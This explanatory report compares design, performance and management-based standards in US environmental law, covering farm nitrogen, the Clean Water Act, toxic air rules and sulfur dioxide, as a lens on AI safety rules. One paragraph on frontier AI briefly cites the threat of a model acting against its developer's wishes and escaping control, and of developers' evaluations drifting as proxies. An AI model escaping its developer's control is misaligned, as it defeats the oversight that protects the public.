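# Design standards and performance standards in environmental law, and whether AI safety rules should prescribe methods or results

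## Rules about methods and rules about results

A government that wants less pollution can prescribe a method or require a result. For example, a dairy farm may lose nitrogen from its manure to the air and to a nearby stream. One rule could require the farmer to inject liquid manure into slots in the ground instead of spreading it over the grass, where much of the nitrogen would escape as ammonia gas. Another could limit the farm's nitrogen losses to 50 kilograms per hectare a year. The farmer could then inject the manure, keep fewer cows, change their feed, or use a method the government hasn't considered.

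The order to inject manure is a design standard, which prescribes a method, device or practice. The cap on nitrogen loss is a performance standard, which sets a result to reach and leaves the method open. Environmental regulators have used both kinds for decades on factories, power plants, cars and farms. Legislators now face the same choice in writing safety rules for artificial intelligence.

An inspector can check the injection rule by looking at the farmer's machinery and fields, but can't see how much nitrogen leaves a field. Some of it drifts off as gas and some seeps down with the rain, over a wide area, with no pipe or chimney to meter. Regulators call this diffuse pollution. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) divides a performance standard into three parts: a requirement in words (protect the stream), a criterion in numbers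 (50 kilograms) and a test that shows whether the firm has met it. The nitrogen rule has the first two but lacks a good test.

### From input to harm

Pollution does its damage at the end of a chain of causes, and a rule can apply at any link.

| Link | On the farm | A rule that applies there |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Fertilizer and feed that the farmer buys | Buy no more than a set amount of fertilizer |
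| Practice | How the farmer stores and spreads manure | Inject manure into the soil |
| Emission | Ammonia and nitrate leaving the fields | Lose no more than 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare |
| Ambient condition | Nitrate in the stream | Keep the stream below a set concentration |
| Harm | Algae choke the stream and fish die | Do not damage the stream |

Lower rows are closer to what the public cares about, but they do not get steadily harder to measure. Nitrate in a stream, for example, is easy to measure by testing a water sample. If forty farms drain into the stream, though, regulators cannot tell from the reading which of them to fine. A limit on nitrate in the stream is an ambient standard, which applies to the condition of the air, water or soil that receives pollution, regardless of who caused it.

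Regulators can also use a farm's accounts to calculate its nutrient surplus. If 300 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare enter the farm in feed and fertilizer, and 180 leave in milk, meat and exported manure, the surplus is 120 kilograms per hectare. That nitrogen has gone into the air, the water or the soil, but the accounts don't show how much went into each. As a measure, the surplus falls somewhere between an input and an emission, and it costs little to calculate.

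A rule also leaves more freedom the further along the chain it applies. Coglianese and Nash (2003) give an example from aviation in *Performance-Based Regulation*, their report on a 2002 workshop where American regulators and researchers compared their experience of such rules. A rule that forbade injuries from crashes would leave airlines and manufacturers enormous discretion, while a rule that an aircraft must have enough engine power to climb quickly leaves much less, though both specify a result. The regulator also needs to know more when the target is far from the harm. To choose a target of 50 kilograms rather than 80, it has to know how a farm's losses affect the stream, and the workshop's participants admitted that regulators sometimes understand such relationships poorly.

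Many real rules fall between a pure design standard and a pure performance standard. An American court remarked in 1988, in a passage that Montgomery and colleagues quote, that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. Regulators often set a technology-based limit, which is a number based on what the best available methods can achieve. The law lets firms choose how to meet the limit, but if only one device on the market can meet it, every firm will buy that device. Regulators can also prescribe a device and add an "equivalency clause" that excuses any firm able to show that something else works as well.

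### Four types of rule

Some rules are hard to place on a scale from "inject manure" to "lose no more than 50 kilograms". The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study of safety rules for hazardous industries such as pipelines and offshore oil, sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one narrow cause of the problem or the problem as a whole. The study's terms for the second distinction are "micro" and "macro"; this report uses "narrow" and "broad".

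| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Design standard: install a particular type of valve; inject manure | Performance standard: keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a set level; lose no more than 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare |
| Broad | Management-based standard: analyze the plant's risks, write a safety plan and follow it | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards; do not damage the stream |

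A management-based standard requires a firm to study its own operations, find what could go wrong, choose controls, write them into a plan, train its staff and revise the plan periodically. Because the firm decides what the plan contains, many people call such rules "performance-based". Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Thomas Menzies reject that label in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, published in The Regulatory Review. The standard doesn't require any particular result, so a refinery that writes a sound plan and follows it has complied even if it has an explosion.

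Regulators use this kind of rule when they cannot easily measure outcomes and the dangers differ so much between plants that no single device would suit them all. It shifts the analysis to the people who know the plant. The regulator then needs staff who can tell a serious plan from one written only to meet the requirement, and small firms may have nobody who can write a serious plan.

A general duty is a broad obligation to avoid harm, which authorities usually enforce after the harm has occurred or when it is imminent. American law, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Such a duty can also prevent accidents. Building staff put out "wet floor" signs because they expect to get in trouble if someone slips. But the incentive weakens as the possible harm grows. Managers may believe that a disaster will never happen,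 and bankruptcy limits what a firm can pay if one does. The National Academies' committee concluded that relying only on penalties after the event may be unacceptable for catastrophes.

### The economic case for setting results

Economists have generally favored performance standards because firms differ and managers know more about their own firms than regulators do. Suppose two plants, A and B, must each cut their emissions by 50 tonnes. A design standard requires both to install a filter that costs $300 per tonne removed, so cutting the full 100 tonnes costs $30,000.

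Plant A could switch to a cleaner fuel for $100 a tonne. A performance standard that requires each plant to cut emissions by 50 tonnes, by whatever method, lets it do so. A now spends $5,000 and B, which still needs the filter, spends $15,000, so the same 100-tonne cut costs $20,000 in total.

Now suppose that A can use the cleaner fuel to cut 100 tonnes, and that the regulator lets A make B's cut as well. The total cost falls to $10,000. B would pay A any price below the $300 a tonne its own filter costs, and A would accept any price above $100. At $200 a tonne, B pays A $10,000 and saves $5,000, while A gains $5,000 after paying for the extra fuel switching. Tradable permits work this way. A tax of $200 on every tonne emitted would have a similar effect, because A would cut its emissions to avoid the tax and B would pay it.

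In *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and the environmental economist Lori Bennear count both the permit and the tax as performance standards, since each attaches a consequence to the quantity a firm emits. They add that shifting cuts from B to A is harmless only if a tonne from one plant does as much damage as a tonne from the other. If B stands beside a school and A in a desert, the $10,000 solution cleans the desert air instead of the air near the school.

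The freedom to choose a method also encourages plants to invent better ones over time. A plant under a limit keeps whatever money an invention saves, while a plant under the filter rule gains nothing from a better method because it must still install the filter. But the freedom can be a burden for small firms, and some would rather be told exactly what to buy than pay engineers to search for a cheaper solution.

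All of these savings depend on knowing what comes out of A's chimney. Suppose nobody can check. A could report a cut of 100 tonnes, collect $10,000 from B and go on burning the old fuel. B would buy no filter, because it had paid for A's cut. The accounts would show 100 tonnes removed at a third of the cost of filters, but the air would be as dirty as before. Under the filter rule, an inspector could at least have visited both plants and checked that the filters were running. As Coglianese and Lazer point out in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), authorities that run taxes or permits must still measure each firm's performance to know what tax it owes or whether it holds enough permits.

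### The official preference and the evidence for it

American federal agencies have had instructions to prefer performance standards for more than thirty years. In 1993 the Clinton White House's *Executive Order #12866* directed them, where feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". Later administrations kept the order, and the clause remains in the White House's *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, the text as amended in 2025. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' rules for the president, went further in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, and called performance standards "generally superior to engineering or design standards". The office replaced that guidance in 2023, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that it withdrew the replacement and reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025.

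Agencies still write design standards. Montgomery and colleagues, who favor performance standards, suggest several reasons: a prescribed device is easier to analyze and inspect, some statutes call for one, and the companies that sell the device may lobby for it. Officials may also fear that firms will exploit a loosely drafted target.

Coglianese thinks that last fear is reasonable. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he describes the reasons for preferring performance standards as "largely theoretical and conjectural". Before publishing their report on the 2002 workshop, he and his co-authors had looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule. They asked the workshop participants, colleagues and an international mailing list, and searched the academic literature, but found none. Bennear and Coglianese later reported the same gap,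 and the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concluded that claims about the merits of different rule types are "too often anecdotal".

The gap applies to only one of the two cost reductions in the example of the two plants. Bennear and Coglianese note that researchers have studied taxes and tradable permits a good deal, and have generally confirmed that these cost less than giving every firm the same limit. That evidence supports the fall from $20,000 to $10,000. They knew of no systematic comparison for the fall from $30,000 to $20,000, where a uniform limit replaces a mandatory device, although this is the step that the official guidance recommends most directly.

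Coglianese also argues that for a performance standard to work, a regulator must be able to define, measure and monitor the performance it wants, and that it can fail at any of these. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, he gives two examples of bad definition. American regulators required medicine containers that children would struggle to open, but adults found them so hard to open that many left them open, which put the pills back within children's reach. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but proved dangerous to children and smaller adults. In both cases, manufacturers had met the standard honestly, but regulators had left out something important and took years to add it.

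An omission in New Zealand's building code was costlier, according to a study that Bennear and Coglianese cite. The code specified results for durability and stability but not for keeping out rain. Builders used cheaper materials that met the code, and rot spread through as many as tens of thousands of homes.

Monitoring can fail even when the required result is well defined, as it did when Volkswagen cheated on American emission tests for years. Coglianese concluded in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

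He does not argue that governments should abandon performance standards, and he grants that any type of rule can invite fraud or have side effects. His examples are also anecdotes, chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such rules fail. They do show where to look for failures. A regulator who leaves the method open has to watch the result more closely than one who prescribes the method.

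### Proxies and how they drift

Regulators who cannot measure a harm usually measure a proxy, which is something that stands in for the harm the rule aims to prevent. The nutrient surplus is a proxy for damage to the stream, and a crash test with a dummy is a proxy for injuries on the road. Design standards rest on proxies as well. A filter on a chimney is a proxy for clean air, and a poor one if nobody maintains it. One worry at the 2002 workshop was that a prescribed method can serve as a "fig leaf", since the regulator may never have found out how much protection the method gives.

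Once a rule targets a proxy, the proxy tends to become a worse measure of what it stands for, a tendency economists call Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Before the rule, surplus and stream damage rise and fall together because both depend on how many cows a farm keeps and how much fertilizer it uses. The rule gives farmers a reason to look for ways to lower the surplus, whether or not they reduce the damage. Some farmers will buy less fertilizer, which helps the stream. Another may truck manure to a neighbor whom the rule does not cover and who spreads it in the same valley. This lowers the farmer's surplus, but the stream receives about as much nitrogen as before. Such workarounds are often cheaper because they avoid the harder work of reducing pollution, so a farmer who refuses to use them has higher costs than competitors who do.

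This can happen without anyone lying, and it happens to regulators too. *Gaming the System* (2011), by the American transport-policy group SSTI, relays an account of the Environmental Protection Agency scoring its ten districts on the number of enforcement actions they completed, with every case counting the same. The districts took up small matters such as asbestos removal and ignored the big polluters, whose cases were harder to bring. The count of cases was accurate, but it no longer tracked how much the agency protected people.

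A proxy becomes a worse measure of harm the more easily firms can change it without changing the harm itself. Firms have little room to do this with a meter fixed in a chimney, as long as nobody tampers with it, because the surest way to lower the reading is to emit less. They have much more room when they calculate the figure themselves. Regulators can also collect a measure without attaching penalties to it. The National Academies' committee suggested this for near misses in hazardous industries, reasoning that they may be too loosely related to major accidents to serve as a legal target but can still help a regulator see whether its rules are working.

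The problem is hardest with rare disasters. A regulator can measure sulfur dioxide every hour, but for nuclear meltdowns it has to rely on a prediction, often from a computer model that the firm itself has built. Participants at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe heard a warning about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm reads its own data in the most flattering way without quite cheating. Complicated models make this worse, because fewer outsiders can check them. The workshop's report suggests that regulators might prefer design standards where the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well.

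AI safety regulation deals with high risks but lacks well-proven technologies for controlling them. It mainly covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop. Regulators fear severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, or acting against its developer's wishes and escaping its control. A regulator cannot wait for such events to happen and count them, so it has to examine things that come earlier. These include a developer's practices, its safety framework (the written plan for finding and reducing severe risks, on which current AI laws largely rely), and evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some developers set a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which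 they must add safeguards or stop. The test result is then a proxy for a harm that may not have occurred yet, and the company that has to pass the test also trains the model being tested.

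## American water and toxic-air law: from limits based on harm to limits based on technology

The United States first tried to clean its rivers by setting standards for the water in them, and to control toxic air pollutants by setting limits strict enough to keep people safe. Both approaches required regulators to start from the harm and work back to how much each polluter could emit, which they rarely managed to do. Congress stopped relying mainly on the river standards in 1972 and on the safety-based air limits in 1990. Each time, it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find out how much pollution good equipment could remove and to set limits at that level.

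### The 1965 law and the problem of proof

The Water Quality Act of 1965 made each state set ambient standards for the rivers and lakes it shared with other states. The state decided what a stretch of water was for, such as drinking, fishing or industry, and how clean it had to be for that use. If the water fell below the standard, the federal government could sue whoever was responsible.

Andreen (2003), in *Evolution of Water Pollution Control*, describes the obstacles to such a suit. Officials had to give the polluter 180 days' notice and show a danger to health or welfare. If the pollution affected only people in the state it came from, the governor had to consent. The judge then had to consider whether the polluter could practically afford to comply. Andreen thinks perhaps the most fundamental weakness was that the government had to show which polluter had caused the violation.

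When waste from many factories together violates a water-quality standard, it is hard to blame any one of them. Suppose a clean river holds 8 milligrams of oxygen per liter and the standard requires at least 5. Ten factories release waste that uses up oxygen as it rots, and each lowers the level by 0.4, which leaves the river at 4. Any one factory can point out that its waste alone would leave the river at 7.6, far above the minimum, and that if it closed, the level would rise only to 4.4, still in violation.

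Officials usually lacked the data for even this calculation. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the effort to replace the law, gave the Senate an example (*Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971*, Congressional Record, 1971). Government auditors had looked up the state permits of 80 industrial plants along 170 miles of the Mississippi and found the amount of waste for only 52. Federal officials had no right to enter a plant and check, and polluters could leave out anything they considered a trade secret.

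The standards were also late. Muskie counted 27 of 54 states and territories with fully approved standards in November 1971, more than four years after the deadline. (Andreen gives 29 states at the end of 1970.) By then officials had issued 14 notices of violation under the 1965 law, and none had led to more than informal talks. An older procedure, which began with a conference between federal and state officials, had led to 51 conferences and one court case since 1956.

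Besides the difficulty of proof, Andreen blames this record on officials who preferred to negotiate and on states that resented federal interference. A short-lived permit program better shows how much trouble the standards caused on their own. In December 1970 President Nixon revived an 1899 law, the Refuse Act, under which factories needed federal permission to discharge waste. The government no longer had to prove that a factory had harmed the river, but it still had to write permits that would keep the river within its standard. Andreen calls this task "nearly hopeless", given how little anyone had measured. When a court stopped the program a year later for lack of environmental reviews, officials had issued twenty permits and had some 23,000 applications waiting.

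### Permits for every pipe

The Clean Water Act of 1972 made it illegal to discharge a pollutant from a "point source", such as a pipe or ditch, without a permit. The permit limits what comes out of the pipe. Muskie had told the Senate that regulators would no longer have to "search for a precise link between pollution and water quality". Instead, they could require the best control technology.

In *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), the Supreme Court wrote that the old standards had concentrated on "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes" of pollution. Under the new law, officials no longer had to work backward from a dirty river to the factories responsible. They could compare a factory's discharge with the limit in its permit, and a factory that exceeded its limit was in violation even if the river was clean.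 Each of the ten factories in the example would have its own limit and could no longer blame the other nine.

Congress kept the ambient standards as a backstop. If a river still failed to meet them after every plant had met its technology-based limit, regulators had to tighten the permits. The permits did not cover diffuse pollution from farms, which does not come out of a pipe.

Limits on discharges from pipes also took work to implement. *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray as Congress Prepares for Debate* (Reed, 1982) described the program as in trouble ten years after Congress created it, but still more workable than the system it replaced.

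### How a method becomes a number

The 1972 law gave industry until July 1977 to meet limits achievable with the "best practicable control technology currently available", and until July 1983 to meet limits achievable with the "best available technology economically achievable". The EPA had to turn these phrases into numerical limits for each industry.

Suppose that the agency wants to limit the solid waste that paper mills release into rivers. It first groups together mills that make similar paper in similar ways, because a limit that suits one process may be impossible for another. It then compares the treatments on the market:

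| Treatment | Solids left per tonne of paper | Can the mills afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| Settling pond | 6 kg | Yes, easily |
| Settling pond and a tank of bacteria | 2 kg | Yes |
| Pond, tank and fine membranes | 0.5 kg | No, many would close |

The agency chooses the pond and tank as its model. It collects measurements from mills that run this equipment well and finds that they average 2 kilograms of waste per tonne of paper but reach 3 on a bad day. It therefore sets a daily maximum of 3 kilograms per tonne. A mill that makes 400 tonnes a day gets a permit for 1,200 kilograms a day. Because the limit applies to the weight of the waste, the mill cannot meet it by adding clean water.

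The mill doesn't have to buy a bacteria tank, so for the mill the limit is a performance standard, but the limit is based on how well a particular tank performs.

For this calculation, the EPA needs to know what the equipment removes and what it costs, and it can learn both by studying mills. The calculation uses no information about the river, such as how many fish 1,200 kilograms of solids would kill.

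### Toxic air pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 used ambient standards, covered in the next section, for common pollutants such as sulfur dioxide. Congress considered some other pollutants too poisonous to leave to the wind to dilute, because people near a factory might breathe a dangerous dose first. For these, the EPA had to set emission limits at the source that provided "an ample margin of safety" for public health, regardless of cost or of what technology could achieve.

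This duty makes sense for a poison with a safe dose. If nobody falls ill below 10 units, a regulator can set the limit at 1 to leave a margin of safety. But Caldart and co-authors explain in *National, regional, and international efforts to advance health, safety, and the environment* that during the 1970s scientists increasingly doubted that many of these pollutants had a safe dose. Even a single exposure to a cancer-causing chemical might do some harm. For a pollutant with no safe dose, the law read literally allowed only a limit of zero, which would have banned chemicals that many industries depended on.

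The EPA did not want to close factories, so it set limits according to what industry could achieve and afford, although the law told it to consider only health. It set them for only a handful of substances, including asbestos, benzene, mercury and vinyl chloride, and environmental groups often had to sue to get even these. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected the agency's reasoning on vinyl chloride and ruled that it had to decide what level was safe before considering cost. By then the work had largely stopped under President Reagan, whose administration opposed new regulation. Politics was part of the reason for so few limits, but the law had also left the agency to choose between closing factories and considering more than health.

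In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 toxic pollutants into the Clean Air Act, so the EPA no longer had to make a case for each before regulating it. Congress also gave the agency a timetable for setting technology-based limits, industry by industry. Limits for large plants start from what the cleanest plants already emit. In an industry with thirty or more plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent.

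Suppose an industry has fifty plants. The cleanest 12 percent are six plants, which emit 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 grams of a solvent for each item they make. Their average is 10 grams, so the EPA cannot set a limit above 10 for existing plants, regardless of what it would cost the other forty-four to comply. It can set a lower limit if it finds the extra cost reasonable. New plants must do at least as well as the best plant of their kind, which here emits 8 grams. Small sources such as workshops usually face milder limits or a list of required practices.

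Under this method, an industry can't easily argue that a limit is impossible, because some of its members already meet it. The EPA issued scores of standards after 1990, compared with a handful in the previous twenty years. But these counts don't measure how many cancers the standards prevented.

Congress kept a test based on harm as a second step. Within eight years of setting a technology-based limit, the EPA must examine the remaining risk and tighten the limit if public health requires it. For cancer, a lifetime risk of one in a million triggers this further step. Uncertainty about safe doses can still delay the later review, but it no longer delays the first round of cuts. Congress also replaced an early risk-based approach to toxic water pollutants with technology-based limits, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favors strong regulation.

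In April 2025 President Trump exempted a list of coal-fired power plants for two years from a stricter toxic-air standard that the EPA had issued in 2024. The Clean Air Act allows such exemptions if the technology to meet a standard is not available and the exemption serves national security.

### Did the water get cleaner?

*Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2017), the largest study of American water quality, uses 50 million pollution readings taken at 240,000 monitoring sites between 1962 and 2001. A revised version (Keiser and Shapiro, 2018) gives the number of sites as 170,000. Pollution fell substantially, and the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001.

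The 2018 version reports that pollution was falling faster before the Clean Water Act of 1972 than after it. The trend alone is therefore little evidence that the new law worked better than the old one.

To find out what the Act caused, Keiser and Shapiro studied the federal grants that helped cities build sewage treatment plants. They compared the water upstream and downstream of these plants, before and after the grants arrived. A general improvement in the river should have shown up on both sides of a plant. They concluded that the grants had caused some of the decline in pollution. Making one mile of river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million in 2014 dollars.

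This is good evidence that paying for treatment equipment makes rivers cleaner. It is weaker evidence that the limits on factories worked, because the comparison does not isolate their effect. It also does not show what a better-run system of ambient standards might have achieved.

The Environmental Integrity Project's *Clean Water Act's Promises Half Kept at Half Century Anniversary* found that 50 percent of assessed river and stream miles still fell short of their standards, almost four decades after the Act's deadline for making all waters safe for fish and swimmers. A river can stay polluted even when every factory on it complies with its technology-based limit, particularly where much of the pollution comes from farms.

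### Cost, incentives and local conditions

Critics have objected to the cost from the beginning. Nixon vetoed the 1972 bill mainly because of its cost to the federal treasury, and Congress promptly overrode him, as Resources' *New Legislation for Water Quality* recounts. Keiser and Shapiro later found that the sewage grants raised nearby house prices by less than the grants cost. Iowa State University's *Keiser* puts the increase at about a quarter of the cost. UC Berkeley News' *Clean Water Act dramatically cut pollution in U.S. waterways* reported that almost all of twenty recent analyses estimated the Clean Water Act's costs to be higher than its benefits.

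These estimates may understate the benefits. As Keiser has pointed out, house prices don't reflect the value people place on a river they don't live near, or on fish they will never see. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that if regulators had to prove that each limit was worth its cost, they would again have to establish the link between discharge and harm, which they had struggled to do before. Requiring a full accounting could therefore bring back the delays of the 1960s. That risk is a good reason to act before the accounting is complete, but it does not show that a given limit is worth its cost.

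Uniform limits also waste money when some plants can cut pollution more cheaply than others. The Center proposes combining the limits with tradable permits, but such permits work poorly for toxic pollutants because it matters where the cuts happen.

Technology-based limits also give firms little reason to do better than the law requires. A paper mill that meets its limit of 3 kilograms gains nothing under the rule by reaching 1. If it shows that 1 kilogram is affordable, the agency may base the next limit on its method. Firms that sell treatment equipment have the opposite incentive, since a stricter limit brings them customers. Congress announced the stricter 1983 stage in advance, giving industry eleven years to look for cheaper ways to meet it. But the pressure to improve depends on the agency revising its limits, whereas a tax on each kilogram would keep rewarding the mill for going lower.

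The last objection is that the same limit applies to a mill on the Mississippi and to one on a small creek, although the creek can absorb far less. The Clean Water Act has a backstop for this reason. Where technology-based limits leave the water too dirty, the EPA must calculate how much a plant can discharge without spoiling it, and set a stricter limit regardless of cost or available technology. This brings back the calculation that Congress wanted to avoid in 1972, though only for the waters that still need it. For years the EPA and the states often took a shortcut by adding a line to the permit that forbade the plant to contribute to any violation of the river's standard.

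### The San Francisco case

San Francisco challenged that shortcut. Its Oceanside plant serves about 250,000 people and treats sewage and rainwater from the same pipes, so heavy rain can overwhelm it and send raw sewage into the Pacific. In 2019 the EPA added two conditions to the plant's permit. They prohibited any discharge that would "contribute to a violation of any applicable water quality standard" and any that created pollution or a nuisance under California law. Neither condition specified what the city had to build or how much it could release.

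In *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (March 2025), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Clean Water Act does not allow such conditions. The Act authorizes any "limitation" necessary to meet or implement water quality standards. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, read this to mean that the EPA must itself work out what a plant has to do. He compared the agency to a school whose teachers respond to a new mathematics standard by telling pupils to make sure they pass the test.

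He also relied on the history of the law. Before 1972 the government could sue polluters over a river's water quality, and Congress had deliberately removed that power. He thought the EPA's conditions would in effect restore it. The Act also has no method for dividing the blame among dozens of plants that discharge into the same water, which suggested to him that Congress had not expected to need one.

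His other main argument was about fairness. The Act's "permit shield" protects a plant from penalties as long as it follows its permit. The shield would give little protection if a city could carry out every specific instruction and still break the law because the ocean was too dirty. Fines can reach $25,000 a day for each violation, and it may take months to discover that the water has fallen below the standard. In a separate suit over the city's other plant, the penalties sought came to $10 billion.

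Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, with Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. She argued that people often set limits in terms of results. An airline limits the weight of a suitcase without telling passengers what to pack, and a doctor can tell a patient to lose 20 pounds without prescribing a diet. She thought the old law had failed because it acted only after the damage and through a very slow procedure, whereas permits apply in advance and their technology-based limits control most of the pollution before the results-based conditions are needed. If a condition was unfair to a particular plant, for example because many others polluted the same water, a court could strike it down, but San Francisco was the only significant discharger at its outfall.

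Barrett's suitcase example shows a weakness in Alito's reading of the word "limitation". He wrote that a rule is not a limitation in the relevant sense if it sets a result and leaves the method open. But a numerical limit on a pipe's discharge also sets a result and leaves the method open, and the majority accepted such limits. In practice, the ruling lets the EPA limit what a plant discharges but not hold the plant responsible for the condition of the water afterward. The EPA may also still prescribe practices, since eight of the nine justices agreed that the Act allows more than numerical limits on discharges.

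The two sides also disagreed about who should have to find out what is needed. The EPA argued that a city knows its own sewers better than a federal agency does, which is the usual reason for setting a result and leaving the method open. Alito replied that the agency has the expertise and can refuse a permit until the city hands over the necessary information. Barrett found this unrealistic, because San Francisco had not updated its plan for sewage overflows since 1991 and refusing it a permit could mean shutting down the city's sewers. Her argument seems stronger to me, because the agency will not get much information by making a threat it cannot sensibly carry out.

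In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit's *City and County of San Francisco v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) struck the two conditions from the permit and sent it back to the EPA. The agency now has to write specific terms in place of a general sentence, and it was already behind on renewing permits. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority, US Supreme Court Holds EPA* (2025), put the average backlog of renewals at 33 percent in October 2024 and warned that outside groups might challenge permits after the ruling. Eric Buescher, a lawyer for the environmental group SF Baykeeper, told KQED that the result could be dirtier water or narrow, restrictive limits on how San Francisco deals with its pollution. He doubted that industry would like those limits any better.

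## Sulfur dioxide from American power plants: one pollutant under three kinds of rule

The United States has regulated sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants in three main ways. A 1971 rule limited how much of the gas a new plant could emit for each unit of heat it produced. A 1979 rule also required new plants to remove a fixed share of the gas, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. A 1990 law capped total emissions from almost all plants, old and new, and let them trade the right to emit. Because the pollutant and the industry stayed the same, this is about as close to a controlled comparison of rule types as environmental law offers. The comparison is still imperfect, because the first two rules didn't cover old plants and the price of low-sulfur coal fell over the period.

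Sulfur dioxide forms when the sulfur in coal burns. It damages people's health, and in the upper air it turns into acid that falls with rain and snow on forests and lakes. A plant's emissions depend on the sulfur in its coal and the share of the gas it removes from its smoke. The sulfur content of American coal varies about tenfold, and most of the cleanest coal is in the West. A plant can cut its emissions by buying cleaner coal or by installing a scrubber, which passes the smoke through a substance such as lime that absorbs the gas.

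### Tall chimneys and the 1971 limit

For existing plants, the Clean Air Act of 1970 relied on ambient standards. The EPA set a maximum concentration of sulfur dioxide in the air, 0.03 parts per million averaged over a year, and each state decided what its plants had to do to meet it. Swift's *How Environmental Laws Work*, a study of how power companies responded to these laws, reports that the EPA allowed over a dozen states to let plants comply by building taller chimneys. The air near the plants then met the standard, although the plants emitted as much as before. The gas also stayed in the air longer, so more of it turned into acid. Congress banned the practice in 1977.

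The 1971 rule limited new plants' chimney emissions to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, roughly the heat in 100 pounds of coal. The limit was technology-based. The EPA had judged that a scrubber could remove about 70 percent of the gas, enough for a plant whose coal would otherwise give off 4 pounds to just comply. But a plant could comply without a scrubber if its coal contained little enough sulfur.

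The limit was far stricter than anything old plants faced, so utilities kept their old plants running. Congress had expected most of them to close before long, but some were still operating 45 years later. Any strict rule that applied only to new plants would have had this effect, whether it prescribed a method or a result.

### The scrubber requirement

In 1977 Congress told the EPA to require new plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise emit. The agency's 1979 rule kept the ceiling of 1.2 pounds and also required plants to remove 90 percent of the gas, or 70 percent if their emissions were below 0.6 pounds. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1981 and acknowledged that, with the technology of the time, even 70 percent removal required some form of scrubber. So although the rule did not name a device, it worked much like a design standard.

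Two invented coals show how the change affected a plant's choices. The figures are pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu.

| Coal | Untreated | 1971 rule | 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, low in sulfur | 1.0 | No scrubber needed; emits 1.0 | Must remove 70%; emits 0.3 |
| Eastern, high in sulfur | 6.0 | Must remove 80%; emits 1.2 | Must remove 90%; emits 0.6 |

Under the 1971 rule, a new plant in Illinois could pay to bring in western coal by rail and save the cost of a scrubber. Under the 1979 rule it needed a scrubber either way, so it had no reason to pay extra for the cleaner western coal. Burning eastern coal with a scrubber would emit twice as much as burning western coal with one. Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action*, written while the EPA was still drafting the rule, pointed out this lost incentive. It also reported that the agency's consultants had examined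 cheaper alternatives that would cut emissions by about as much as the draft.

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School blamed coal politics for compulsory scrubbing. They made their case in a 1980 article and in the book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, whose subtitle calls the result a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". According to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act* (1981), which summarizes the article, Congress had to decide whether to lower the 1.2-pound ceiling and whether to make every new plant scrub. Utilities and eastern coal producers would have blocked making both changes, while environmentalists and eastern coal producers opposed leaving both rules as they were. That left a choice between a lower ceiling that plants could meet in any way they liked and the old ceiling with compulsory scrubbing.

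A lower emissions limit would have pushed utilities toward western coal, so eastern producers and the United Mine Workers wanted compulsory scrubbing instead. Environmental groups took their side, and a Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulfur coal was "having a hard time getting a market". The groups wanted to keep western air clear, and western plants could meet the 1971 limit without cleaning their smoke because low-sulfur coal was already the cheapest there. Ackerman and Hassler thought compulsory scrubbing made sense for the West but backfired in the Midwest, where high-sulfur coal was cheaper and far more people breathed the air.

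Lowell Smith, who worked for the EPA, and Russell Randle, who had recently left it, both had inside knowledge of the agency's analysis and disputed the claim that the rule was a costly failure. Their 1981 paper *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, written in a private capacity, argued that the Yale authors had mostly attacked the 1978 draft, which would have required nearly every plant to remove about 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide. The 70 percent option in the final rule allowed a cheaper kind of scrubber and cut the projected capital cost by $34 billion. The agency's consultants expected emissions in 1995 to be 14 percent lower than under the 1971 rule, with reductions in every region, and capital costs between 1983 and 2000 to be $48 billion instead of $40 billion.

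These were forecasts, and they assumed that the cheaper scrubber would work as planned, although utilities had only begun to build the first three full-scale plants with it. They still give reason to doubt that the final rule would leave the air dirtier than the old one. Smith and Randle added that the same analysis found almost no difference in cost between the final rule and a lower ceiling that let utilities choose their method. If so, most of the waste Ackerman and Hassler described came from the draft rule rather than the final one.

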